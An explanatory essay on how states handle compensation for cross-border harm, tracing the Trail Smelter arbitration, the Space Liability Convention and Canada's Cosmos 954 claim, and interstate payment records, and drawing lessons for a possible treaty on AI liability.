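# Why states rarely use liability treaties for cross-border harm, and what that implies for an AI liability treaty

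## Who can be made to pay when harm crosses a border

Transboundary harm is physical, financial or environmental damage that an activity in one state, or under its control, causes in another. Examples include smoke drifting across a border and a satellite falling on another state's territory. Some treaties let the injured government formally demand compensation from the other government, which is called an interstate claim. Governments almost never make these claims. The 1972 Space Liability Convention has led to one formal claim in more than fifty years, Canada's against the Soviet Union over the satellite Cosmos 954.

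That record matters to anyone considering a similar treaty for artificial intelligence. Suppose a developer (a company that trains and releases AI models) works in one country, and one of its systems shuts down a power grid in another country in winter, killing people. Would a treaty between the two countries make anyone pay? Would it make the developer or its government take more care beforehand? The answers could differ, because a government could compensate every victim while the developer changed nothing.

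Both answers depend on who can owe money in the first place, and the usual starting point for that is a dispute about smoke.

### The Trail Smelter

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada ran one of the continent's largest zinc and lead smelters at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. In 1925 and 1927 it built two 409-foot stacks and raised production. Sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to about 10,000 in 1930, and the gas drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the treaty and the two awards that followed.

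A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid farmers one by one for about two years. The settlements ended around August 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the two governments had taken over. They referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing US-Canadian body for border questions. *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), the commission's report, put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The commissioners refused claims for lost trade and lost county taxes as too remote.

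Their findings were not binding. In 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing, and in 1935 the two governments signed a convention in which Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and both sides agreed to let three arbitrators (an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman) decide the rest. Canada entered the arbitration by choice, and the tribunal later observed that Canada had assumed international responsibility for the damage in the convention. So the case is a poor guide to what happens when the other government refuses to arbitrate.

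The United States claimed $2,100,011, including interest, for the period from 1932 to October 1937. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of that. It compensated damage to farmland and timber. It found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock or town property, thought the losses of local businesses too indirect, and declined to reimburse the American government for its investigations. The timber award was partly guesswork, because neither government had surveyed the condition of the trees in January 1932.

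The tribunal's final award of 1941 declared that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its ..." so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and the claimant establishes the injury by clear and convincing evidence. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution and relied on US Supreme Court rulings in disputes between American states. They held Canada itself responsible in international law for the conduct of a private company's smelter. Lawyers have since generalised the award's principle into the no-harm rule, under which every state, with or without a treaty, must take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant damage abroad.

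The tribunal also set operating rules for the smelter. It capped sulphur emissions at between zero and eleven tons an hour, depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. If the recorder six miles below the plant showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two successive twenty-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour. If the air was too still to disperse the gas, the smelter had to stop. Either government could ask for changes after 1942, and a panel of scientists would decide.

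Compensation for later damage would be due even if the smelter obeyed every limit, but only once the two governments had arranged how to handle the claims. The United States had wanted a fixed sum each time the recorders measured a concentration above a set level. The tribunal refused because this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. The idea of compensation without proof of loss is therefore at least eighty years old, and the tribunal's objection is relevant to anyone who wants to include it in a treaty.

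The company did become more careful. It told the International Joint Commission that its new plants for turning sulphur into acid would cost more than $10 million, most of it already spent. That is over twenty times the $428,000 awarded in the two damage rulings, and the company committed the money before any tribunal existed, though the American government was already complaining. Emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, which the tribunal attributed partly to the Depression, and by 1935 they had doubled to 6,800. Government pressure and the prospect of direct controls seem to have influenced the company more than liability for the damage, but the evidence does not separate their effects cleanly.

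Fifteen years passed between Stroh's complaint and the final award. The case closed only in 1950, when the United States returned $8,828.19 that it had not used, according to EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution*.

### Three routes to compensation

The Trail Smelter case combined three routes to compensation that lawyers now treat separately, each with its own claimant and burden of proof. A company paid farmers directly, a government paid for damage without any finding that it had been careless, and a tribunal held that government to a duty under international law.

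| Route | Who claims, and against whom | Where | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The injured state, against the state that broke a rule | Negotiation, or an international court or tribunal whose jurisdiction both states accept | A broken international duty, the loss, and the link between them |
| State liability | The injured state, against the state that the treaty designates | Diplomatic channels, then any body that the treaty provides | The loss and its cause; no broken rule |
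| Civil liability | The victims, against the company running the activity | National courts | The loss and its cause; under most of these treaties, no fault |

Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks international law must repair the consequences. In 2015, the International Court of Justice held Nicaragua responsible for harm from activities that violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) discusses that ruling alongside others that show how narrow this route is. In the 2015 judgment, the Court also found that neither country had proved significant transboundary environmental harm by the other. In 2010, it found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina before authorising pulp mills on their shared river, but it ordered no compensation and held that a declaration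 of the breach was a sufficient remedy.

The no-harm rule only requires a state to take care, so a careful state owes nothing under it, however bad the accident. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered how this applies to states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. As Pemmaraju recounts, a sponsoring state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage its contractor causes. A careless state is liable only if its own failure caused the damage, and the chamber would not presume that link. If the state was careful and the contractor cannot pay, the victims bear the loss. The chamber suggested a trust fund to fill this gap.

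Under a state liability treaty, a state pays for cross-border damage even if it broke no rule. For example, the Space Liability Convention requires a state that launches an object to pay for the damage the object does when it falls to the ground in another country, however careful the launch was.

Under a civil liability treaty, governments agree to let victims sue the company responsible in national courts. The oil pollution conventions, for example, let a fisherman harmed by a tanker spill sue the shipowner, without his government having to decide whether to pursue a dispute with another state.

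A drafter must also choose how much the claimant has to prove. Under fault liability, the claimant must show carelessness or intent. Strict and absolute liability require no proof of fault, but strict liability usually leaves the defendant some defences, commonly including war, while absolute liability leaves almost none. The Space Liability Convention applies absolute liability to damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and fault liability to damage to another state's objects in space.

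If liability for an AI accident depended on fault, the injured side would have to find out what the developer knew, what it tested and what it left out, mostly from records in the other country. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) warns that under negligence rules, the victim or the taxpayer bears the cost of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or avoided. AI failures often surprise developers, so this could be a large share of the harm.

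Under strict or absolute liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove causation. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States did not have to prove that the smelter was badly run, and more than 96 per cent of its claim still failed.

### Who the International Law Commission thinks should pay

The International Law Commission, the expert body that drafts and develops international law for the UN General Assembly, began work on state responsibility in 1955. It soon had to decide what to do about harm from activities that are lawful but dangerous. Pemmaraju, who led the later part of this work, traces the Commission's decision to the view of Roberto Ago, then in charge of the topic. Ago thought that liability for risk needed separate treatment because it rested on an entirely different basis from responsibility for wrongs. *Reparations, Climate Change,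 and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) gives a more political history. Members from Europe and the Global South wanted rules on transboundary harm alongside the rules on injuries to foreigners and their property. The members could not agree on either set, so they retreated to the general question of what follows when a state breaks a duty of any kind.

In 1978 the International Law Commission took up, as a separate topic, liability for the harmful results of acts that international law does not prohibit. For most of the next two decades, its members could not agree on who should be liable. Julio Barboza, who led the work from 1985 to 1996, first proposed that states be strictly liable. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. By the mid-1990s he proposed instead that the operator be strictly liable and the state liable only for its own lack of care.

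Developing countries also objected, with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind, that a host government should not have to answer for risks it neither managed nor had the means to understand. The Bhopal plant was in India, but an American company, Union Carbide, controlled it. A country that hosts a foreign developer's data centres could raise the same objection.

In 1997 the International Law Commission split the topic again and took up prevention first. Some governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, would have dropped compensation. The prevention articles of 2001 require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the neighbours it might harm, who get no veto. The Commission recommended turning the articles into a convention, but in July 2015 its web page on the subject, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*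 (2015), still listed no treaty based on them. Pemmaraju argues that court rulings have made the core duties customary law, which binds states without a treaty. He is defending his own work, but the judgments he relies on do support him on due care and consultation.

The 2006 principles cover harm that happens even though the state took proper care. They aim to ensure prompt and adequate compensation, and they place liability primarily on the operator, without proof of fault, with industry or state funds as a supplement. The principles are not binding. The UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) shows that the Commission had asked for a convention on the prevention articles but sought only endorsement of the principles. According to the commentary, one reason for this was to avoid having to harmonise national laws.

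The definition of "operator" would matter a good deal for AI. The operator is whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. That fits a smelter well, and it fits a developer that runs its model on its own servers. It may not fit a developer that published its model for anyone to download, since somebody else is running the model by the time of the accident.

The other definition, of harm, limits both texts to damage that an activity causes through its physical consequences. According to Xue's *Transboundary Damage in International Law* (2003), the Commission debated including economic and financial activities but left them out because it thought they needed different rules. A wrecked power station would probably qualify, and so would an activity with only a small chance of a disaster. A market crash or a wave of automated fraud would probably not, however large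 the losses. Pemmaraju reports proposals to extend the duty of care to cyberattacks, where the damage is often financial, but the articles themselves are still limited to physical consequences.

On whether states must pay when they have broken no rule, the International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that "State liability is accepted essentially in the case of outer space activities." Because "essentially" leaves room for exceptions, it is safer to call the Space Liability Convention the main treaty that places primary liability on states than the only one. The 2025 article on reparations correctly groups space with nuclear energy and oil pollution as fields of strict liability, but the nuclear and oil treaties make the operator or the shipowner liable first. Practice outside the treaties has not moved towards making states pay either. Some lawyers wanted strict liability to be a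 general principle for all transboundary damage, but Xue concludes that governments' actions after the Chernobyl reactor accident did not support their view.

The Commission advised states to negotiate specific agreements for particular hazardous activities. Without one for AI, a government whose people were harmed by a foreign AI system would have to rely on the no-harm rule and prove that the other government had been careless. Even if that government had not been careless, the victims could still try to sue the company.

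## How a claim works: Canada and the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954

The Space Liability Convention sets out a procedure for collecting compensation. Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 is the only direct evidence of how much the treaty's terms help a claimant in practice.

### The procedure, article by article

The treaty took almost ten years to negotiate. Li (2025) recounts in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the bargaining, with Hungary as go-between for the Soviet side. The negotiators had to decide whether a claimant must show fault, how much it can recover, and whether it must first try the other state's courts. They also had to decide how to stop talks over a claim from dragging on indefinitely, and their solution is the weak part of the treaty.

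Article I defines damage as "loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health", together with loss of or damage to property, whoever owns it. The definition does not mention clean-up costs, lost income or harm to the environment as such. The launching state pays, and the same article defines this as any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, even if the launch fails. If there are several launching states, Articles IV and V let the claimant demand the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost afterwards.

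Article II makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground. The state's only defence, under Article VI, is that the claimant state or someone it represents caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. A launching state whose activity broke international law cannot use this defence. Article VII excludes damage to the launching state's nationals, and to foreigners who took part in the launch or were at the site by invitation.

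Only states may claim under the treaty. Article VIII lets three states act for an injured person: the state of nationality, the state where the damage happened and the state of permanent residence. If all three decline, the victim gets nothing under the treaty but can still sue in the launching state's courts. A state need not exhaust those courts before it claims, but Article XI forbids it to pursue the same damage through the treaty and the courts at the same time.

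Under Article IX, a state presents its claim through diplomatic channels. If it has no diplomatic relations with the launching state, it can ask a third state to deliver the claim, or submit it through the UN Secretary-General if both the claimant and the launching state are UN members. Article X gives the claimant one year from the damage, or from the identification of the launching state if that comes later. This deadline applies even if the full extent of the damage is unknown, but the claimant may revise its claim within a year of learning the full extent.

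Under Article XII, compensation must restore the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage, in accordance with international law and "the principles of justice and equity". The treaty sets no ceiling or formula. Canada found this too vague and argued unsuccessfully that the law of the victim's own country should set the measure, so that a person hit by a satellite would not receive less than a person hit by a car. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) records that Canada abstained, along with Iran, Japan and Sweden, when the UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 93 votes to none.

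If a year of negotiation produces no settlement, Article XIV provides for a three-member claims commission. Each side appoints one member, and the two sides choose the chair together. Under Article XIX, the commission's decision is binding only if both governments have agreed that it will be. Otherwise the commission issues a recommendation, which they must consider in good faith. The launching state therefore has an absolute duty to pay, but no one can set a binding amount without its consent.

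### A reactor over northern Canada

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a surveillance satellite with a uranium-fuelled reactor, on 18 September 1977. It began to malfunction within weeks. On 24 January 1978 it entered the atmosphere near Canada's west coast, broke up, and scattered radioactive debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Canadian government's page *COSMOS 954* gives the affected area as 124,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of England.

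Most of what is known about the next few months comes from Canada's Statement of Claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces on its website with the final agreement in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). The statement's complaints about Soviet conduct give only Canada's side.

According to Canada, the Soviet Union gave no warning. On the day of the crash, Canadian officials questioned the Soviet ambassador, mainly about the reactor. He replied that his government had expected the satellite to come down that day, that some pieces might land around the Aleutian Islands, and that the design ensured the reactor would be completely destroyed on re-entry. He said any contamination would be insignificant and local, and offered to send specialists. The Canadians answered that they urgently needed information.

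Canada repeated its questions in January, twice in February and again in April. The Soviet embassy described the reactor in a note of 21 March and sent a more useful one on 31 May, four months after the crash. By then Canada had finished the first phase of the search, which accounted for 86 per cent of the operation's total cost. Nobody can say how much money earlier answers would have saved, but the episode shows a limit of absolute liability. Although Canada did not have to prove what the Soviet Union had known about the satellite, it still needed that information to find the debris. The Convention's procedure sets no penalty for answering late.

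The Canadian Armed Forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board had begun searching on the first day, in Operation Morning Light. The first phase lasted until 20 April 1978 and the second until 15 October. The United States offered help within minutes of the re-entry and sent equipment and experts. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them enough to kill. According to Schwartz and Berlin, the recovered fragments weighed 65 kilograms in total. The Atomic Energy Control Board estimated that they amounted to about 0.1 per cent of the satellite's power source.

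Identifying the satellite as Soviet was easy. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and a Soviet delegate acknowledged the satellite before a UN subcommittee in February. The note of 31 May confirmed that the debris in the Northwest Territories came from it.

### The date of the claim

Canada presented its Statement of Claim on 23 January 1979, one day inside the one-year limit in Article X. Some accounts give March. A claim made then would have been about two months late, and the Soviet Union could have objected to it on that ground alone.

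Canada filed its claim with a note of 23 January 1979, according to *Canada: Claim Against the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), which reprints the diplomatic correspondence. A second note, of 15 March, supplied the schedule of costs for the second phase of the search and a list of recovered debris. Christol (1980), in *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, also cites an official Canadian communiqué of 23 January. *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported the claim two days later, although the sum it gave was too low. The main text of Schwartz and Berlin's article dates the filing to 23 March, but this looks like a slip, since their own footnote dates the statement to 23 January. They also put the re-entry a day early.

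Canada therefore used Article X as its drafters intended, filing before the deadline and sending the remaining documents afterwards. The March note also gave a somewhat lower figure for the second-phase costs than the January statement, but later accounts use the January total, and so do the calculations below.

### What Canada asked for, and what it left out

| | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) | Share claimed |
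|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, January to April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II, April to October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Whole operation | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

Canada claimed only its incremental costs, meaning those it would not have paid if the satellite had burned up. The Press listed overtime, extra travel and equipment rental among the likely items, and excluded regular salaries and the use of the government's own equipment. In *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), Lee and Sproule, who worked in Canada's foreign ministry, attribute this to a strict reading of Article XII. If compensation is meant to restore Canada to the condition it would have been in without the crash, it does not cover a soldier's ordinary pay, which Canada would have paid anyway.

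This reading treats soldiers' time as free, even though troops and aircraft that spend three months looking for a reactor can't do anything else in those months, and a government could have put a reasonable price on that. As the table shows, the rule excluded 63 per cent of the bill in the first phase, when the armed forces were presumably doing much of the work with their own people and machines, but only 15 per cent in the second. The same reading would reduce the claim of a government that responded to an AI accident with its own engineers, but would hardly affect one that hired contractors.

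Canada also left out interest on its costs, which Schwartz and Berlin think it could properly have included. The statement reserved a right to interest only on an award by a claims commission, and only from the date of that award, so the Soviet Union would owe no interest for the time spent negotiating. At an illustrative rate of 10 per cent a year, simple interest between the claim and the settlement would have added about C$1.3 million.

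The third omission was the American contribution, which Schwartz and Berlin estimate at $3 million, $2 million of it incremental. The United States had never made repayment a condition of its help, and Canada had no legal duty to reimburse it. Claiming money that Canada had neither spent nor owed would have fitted badly with a treaty that restores the claimant to its earlier condition. The United States could hardly have made its own claim, since the satellite had not damaged American people or property. The Convention does not cover the cost of a friendly state's help unless the injured state has agreed to pay for it.

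Canada's claim was therefore cautious. Canada said it had included only reasonable costs that the crash had directly caused and that it could calculate with reasonable certainty. This caution probably made sense, because the legal case was weaker than the phrase "absolutely liable" suggests.

### Whether radioactive litter is damage to property

Nobody died in the crash or claimed an injury, and the debris hit no buildings. Canada argued that the debris was "damage to property" because it had made part of the country unfit for use.

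Peter Haanappel, a legal scholar, had already disputed this in 1978. In his view, the debris had caused no measurable damage to the Canadian environment, and the treaty's definition of damage could "by no stretch of the imagination" cover the cost of preventing damage that had not yet happened. If he was right, the Soviet Union owed Canada nothing under the treaty, even though its liability for damage was absolute.

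Schwartz and Berlin offer the fullest reply. Berlin worked for the Canadian government, although the two wrote in a personal capacity. They argue that property is damaged when it becomes less useful for the purposes its owners value. A physical change alone isn't enough, since rain that irrigates a rice field may flood a building site. Land that might contain lethal fragments is less useful for hunting, travelling or living on, even if the ground looks the same as before.

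Schwartz and Berlin add that uncertainty is itself part of the damage, and give a hypothetical example. An army on manoeuvres strays across a border and lays mines, and afterwards can't say how many or where. The neighbouring state sweeps the whole area and finds a few. Schwartz and Berlin would let it recover the cost of the entire sweep, even if the sweep had found nothing, because the whole area was unusable until somebody had checked it. This part of their argument bears most directly on AI. If a foreign AI system had tampered with a few computers in a national power grid, the operators would have to inspect every computer in the grid, and most of the cost might be for inspecting machines that turned out to be fine.

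International tribunals award damages even when the exact amount of the loss is impossible to prove. Canada avoided this difficulty anyway by cleaning up the debris, which let it claim documented expenses instead of a loss that was hard to value.

The sparse population is a more serious problem for Canada's claim than Schwartz and Berlin allow. They say the Soviet Union could have resisted the bill by showing that the clean-up was unreasonably expensive compared with leaving the debris where it fell. The operation is open to that objection because it cost C$14 million, took place on thinly populated land and recovered about a thousandth of the power source. Canada's best answer would have been to point to the people who did live there. At Baker Lake, residents asked a visiting officer what radiation would do to the caribou, to the fish and to them. Schwartz and Berlin suggest that such anxiety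 could count as an "impairment of health", though they treat this as a supporting argument.

### Searching and preventing

Much of Operation Morning Light consisted of searching for fragments and keeping people away from them until the search was finished, rather than cleaning up existing damage. Canada argued that international law had obliged it to limit the harm, and that it would not have needed the operation if the satellite had not crashed.

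Schwartz and Berlin compare three owners whose houses are in the path of a fire. One rebuilds after the house has burned down, another puts the fire out halfway through, and the third digs a trench and saves the house. The law compensates the first two for their expenses, and they think it would be perverse to refuse the third, since a sensible legal system encourages people to keep losses small. They accept that this compensation must have limits. A state with a permanent team for falling satellites could not bill the launching states for its annual budget. A state that had made extensive preparations along the expected path of Skylab, the American space station that fell in July 1979, would have been a hard case.

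Their argument is strong as policy but has little support in the text, because Article I covers damage and does not mention preventive measures. The US Senate committee staff who studied the treaty in 1972 thought that it excluded remote losses, electronic interference and trespass without injury. They did not address the cost of averting an immediate physical threat, so their report supports neither side. Burke (1984), in *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, concluded that the case showed a need to change how the treaty measures damages. Canada had a good claim for the cost of removing fragments and a reasonable one for the cost of searching the area around them. If the satellite had come down just outside Canadian waters, and Canada had paid to keep the debris from drifting ashore, its claim would have depended entirely on the reasoning in Schwartz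 and Berlin's third-house example.

The Soviet Union could also have argued that Canada chose the expensive option by declining its offer of help. Li thinks this would have failed, because Article XXI of the Convention makes such assistance depend on the injured state's request and leaves both sides' rights unaffected. The Soviet Union may also have suspected that the search was partly an intelligence operation to study the satellite, and could have objected to the costs on that ground. Schwartz and Berlin found no evidence that a substantial part of the claimed costs had that purpose, and agree that any such costs would have been inadmissible.

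### Whether trespass is enough

Canada also argued that the satellite's entry, by "the mere fact of the trespass", violated Canadian sovereignty and created a duty to pay. On this theory, Canada would not have needed to show any damage.

Schwartz and Berlin, who otherwise defend the claim, call this part of it extremely weak. The Trail Smelter tribunal had required serious injury, and so had the Lake Lanoux tribunal in 1957, in a dispute between Spain and France about an upstream state's use of a river. Australia and New Zealand had argued in 1973 that fallout from French nuclear tests violated their sovereignty whether or not anyone could prove harm, but the International Court of Justice never decided the point, because France committed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Canada's best precedent was the *I'm Alone* case of 1935, in which the United States had to pay Canada $25,000 for sinking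 a Canadian-registered ship that was smuggling liquor, although Canada had lost no money. But a US government vessel had sunk that ship deliberately, and nobody thought the Soviet Union had meant its satellite to crash in Canada.

There is also a practical argument against liability for harmless intrusions. States that expose one another to similar risks come out about even in the long run if each bears its own small losses, and they avoid the expense of disputing claims. The argument weakens as the risks become less equal, so it would work poorly between a country with several leading AI developers and a country with none.

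Even if general international law did recognise trespass without harm, Canada would have had trouble using it. The Convention defines what damage "means", which suggests a complete list, and the Soviet delegate had opposed nominal damages during the negotiations. Schwartz and Berlin expect that the Soviet Union would have argued, correctly in their view, that the Convention replaces the older and vaguer rules between its parties. A state that takes the benefit of absolute liability has to accept the narrow definition of damage too. On this view a liability treaty can remove existing claims as well as create new ones, and the drafters of one for AI would need to say whether it does.

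Canada also argued from general law that absolute liability for very risky activities had become binding on all states, even without a treaty. The International Law Commission later concluded that governments accept state liability "essentially" for outer space, which gives this argument little support. None of these wider arguments increased the amount Canada claimed, which consisted entirely of search and clean-up costs, so the trespass argument was only a fallback.

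### Three meetings and a round number

The Soviet Union was slow to address Canada's claim. In May 1979 it replied by citing the treaties on returning astronauts and fallen space objects, which had some bearing on trespass but little on compensation. In late September a Soviet diplomat in New York told the Canadians to expect a proper response. At the end of October, the Canadian foreign ministry told Christol that it was still waiting.

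Negotiations began in February 1980, and the two sides met again in June and November. By the June meeting, the Convention's one-year period for diplomacy had ended, however it was counted, and Canada could have called for a claims commission but did not. On 2 April 1981, the Canadian ambassador and a Soviet deputy foreign minister signed a three-article protocol in Moscow under which the Soviet Union would pay C$3 million.

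The settlement covered 50 per cent of the claim and 21 per cent of the cost of the operation, which left Canadian taxpayers to pay the remaining C$10.97 million. About C$7.93 million of that shortfall, or 72 per cent, was costs that Canada had chosen not to claim, and only C$3.04 million was money it claimed but did not receive. Tougher negotiation could at most have doubled the payment, whereas a broader reading of Article XII could have more than doubled the claim.

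The protocol also ended Canada's right to ask for more if further damage appeared, which Canada had reserved in its Statement of Claim. Canada accepted the C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters" connected with the satellite while most of the reactor core was still missing.

Lee and Sproule write that Canada accepted half of its claim after considering earlier lump-sum settlements, whether it was worth prolonging the talks, and various political factors. They reject as an oversimplification the idea that the settlement shows the Convention's compensation to be inadequate. They were defending their own ministry's work, but their explanation is plausible. The weakness of the claims commission probably mattered as well. If Canada had gone to a commission, it would have had to pay for the proceedings and risk an adverse ruling on "damage to property", and without Soviet consent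 it could have won only a recommendation. An immediate settlement of three million dollars was an attractive alternative.

### Did anyone apply the Convention?

The protocol refers to "the claim advanced by Canada" and to a sum of money, but it does not mention the Convention, liability, damage or compensation (Government of Canada, 1981). Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this.

Li regards the case as a success for the Convention and credits the treaty with a pivotal role in the settlement. Because liability was absolute, the two governments could concentrate on the amount without spending time on whether Soviet engineers had been careless. The Convention also gave Canada a form for its demand and a standard for calculating it. Pietkiewicz (2023), in *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice*, disagrees, concluding from the protocol that the Convention has never been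 used. In this view, the two states solved their problem by ordinary diplomacy, and nobody yet knows how an international tribunal would apply the treaty.

Much of the disagreement is about words. Canada invoked the Convention in the sense that its formal claim relied on it, as the first paragraph of its statement says. It also followed the treaty's procedure by presenting the claim through diplomatic channels and within the one-year limit. But no commission or court applied the treaty's rules to the facts, and the Soviet Union never accepted in the settlement that those rules obliged it to pay. The C$3 million was close to what lawyers call an ex gratia payment, which a state makes without admitting a legal duty, though the protocol does not use the term.

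A single case can't show whether the Convention changed the outcome. The Soviet Union might have paid something anyway, as Canada did over the smelter in 1935 with no liability treaty in force. But it was paying a Cold War adversary for an accident in which nobody was hurt, and Soviet lawyers distrusted unwritten international law and preferred obligations that states had expressly accepted. The Convention, which their own government had helped to write, was probably the most persuasive document Canada could have shown them.

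The settlement is a weak precedent. The sum is round and almost exactly half of the claim, which looks more like a compromise on the total than a judgment on each item. A future claimant can cite it to show that a launching state once paid after a claim for search and clean-up costs, but it doesn't show which of those costs the Soviet Union accepted, or whether the Soviet Union accepted that radioactive debris on empty land was damage.

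## How often states have claimed, and for how much

How rare interstate claims are depends on whether one counts formal claims, settlements or court awards. Settlements usually include no admission that the payer owed the money. Cosmos 954 led to a formal claim and a settlement but no court award. Court awards are the rarest outcome. Before its 2018 award in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, the International Court of Justice had awarded compensation only twice, in any kind of case, since it began work in 1946, according to a case note on the 2018 judgment. It has made one more award since, against Uganda in 2022.

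The table lists the best-known sums that one government agreed to pay another, or that an international body ordered it to pay, for cross-border damage. It leaves out payments by companies to foreign victims. Sums are in US dollars unless otherwise marked.

| Dispute | Sum fixed | Legal basis | Claimed | Agreed or awarded | Time since damage began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter fumes, US and Canada | 1938 | 1935 convention, then arbitration | 2,100,011 for 1932–37 | 350,000 agreed for earlier damage, 78,000 awarded | About 12 years |
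| Fallout from the US Bikini test on Japanese fishermen | 1955 | None admitted | No figure in the agreement | 2 million | 10 months |
| Flooding that US landowners blamed on Canada's Gut Dam | 1968 | 1965 arbitration agreement, then settlement | About 653,000 | 350,000 | About 17 years |
| Cosmos 954, Canada and the Soviet Union | 1981 | Space Liability Convention invoked, then settlement | C$6.04 million | C$3 million | 3 years |
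| Environmental damage from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 2005 (last awards) | Security Council resolution | About 85 billion | About 5.3 billion | About 15 years |
| Colombian herbicide spraying, Ecuador v. Colombia | 2013 | Lawsuit, then settlement | No figure in the application | 15 million | About 13 years |
| Channels dug in a wetland, Costa Rica v. Nicaragua | 2018 | Earlier finding that Nicaragua violated Costa Rica's territory | 6.71 million | 378,891 with interest | 7 years |
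| War and occupation, Congo v. Uganda | 2022 | Earlier finding of unlawful force | 11.35 billion | 325 million | 23 years |

### What the payments had in common

The fastest payment was also the one that relied least on law. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In January 1955, the United States paid Japan $2 million ex gratia, meaning without accepting legal liability. That is about $24 million in today's money, more than either the Cosmos 954 payment or the herbicide payment.

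The Gut Dam claims took much longer, although the United States and Canada were friendly neighbours and the sum was modest. Landowners on the American shore of Lake Ontario blamed the dam for damage in 1951 and 1952. Congress did not pass a law letting a federal agency collect their claims until August 1962, according to the US National Archives, and the two governments did not agree to set up a tribunal until March 1965. The case ended in a settlement, as the American agent reported in *Canada—United States Settlement Of Gut Dam Claims* (1969).

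Ecuador sued Colombia on 31 March 2008 and withdrew the case in September 2013 (International Court of Justice press release, *Aerial Herbicide Spraying (Ecuador v. Colombia)*, 2013), five days before hearings were due to start. Colombia agreed to pay $15 million towards development projects in the Ecuadorian border region, according to EcoAmericas' *Colombia, Ecuador reach aerial-spray accord*. It also agreed not to spray in a zone near the border and to have a joint commission check on spraying outside it (Chuffart, *Aerial Herbicide Spraying Case Removed from the ICJ’s List*, 2013).

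Canada and the Gut Dam claimants settled for about half of what they asked for, whereas the tribunals and commissions in the table awarded between 3 and 6 per cent. That doesn't show that settling pays better, because the claims were built differently. Canada had cut its bill by more than half before it filed. Congo asked for $5.7 billion for general damage to its economy, and the Court awarded nothing for this because Congo had not shown a direct enough link to Uganda's conduct. It is more useful to compare each award with what the other side said it owed. Nicaragua had argued that it owed no more than $188,504, and the Court awarded about twice that. Uganda had argued that it owed no money because the earlier ruling against it was reparation enough.

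Only Iraq and Uganda had to pay more than $15 million. In both cases, an authoritative body had established wrongdoing before anyone discussed the amount. The UN Security Council declared in 1991 that Iraq was liable for direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait, including environmental damage. It set up the UN Compensation Commission to process the claims and paid them from a levy on Iraqi oil exports, so Iraq's willingness to pay hardly mattered. In Congo's case, the Court had found in 2005 that Uganda had used force unlawfully and occupied the Congolese district of Ituri. Costa Rica also had a ruling in its favour before the argument over money, but Nicaragua's digging had affected only about six hectares. An earlier finding of wrongdoing seems to make a large award possible only if the damage is also large.

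An AI accident would probably resemble the smaller cases. If a private developer's system damaged a foreign power grid, nobody would have already found that the developer's government had broken international law. Every payment above $15 million in the table followed such a finding, and a serious grid failure could cost far more than that.

Even the large awards look small beside the harm. In the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the judges thought the evidence pointed to 10,000 to 15,000 deaths attributable to Uganda but could not settle on a number. They awarded a single sum of $225 million for all harm to people, including injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers and the displacement of at least 100,000 people. If the whole sum had been for the deaths, it would have come to $15,000 to $22,500 per death. The Court explained that bodies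 dealing with mass claims often accept weaker proof and award less as a result.

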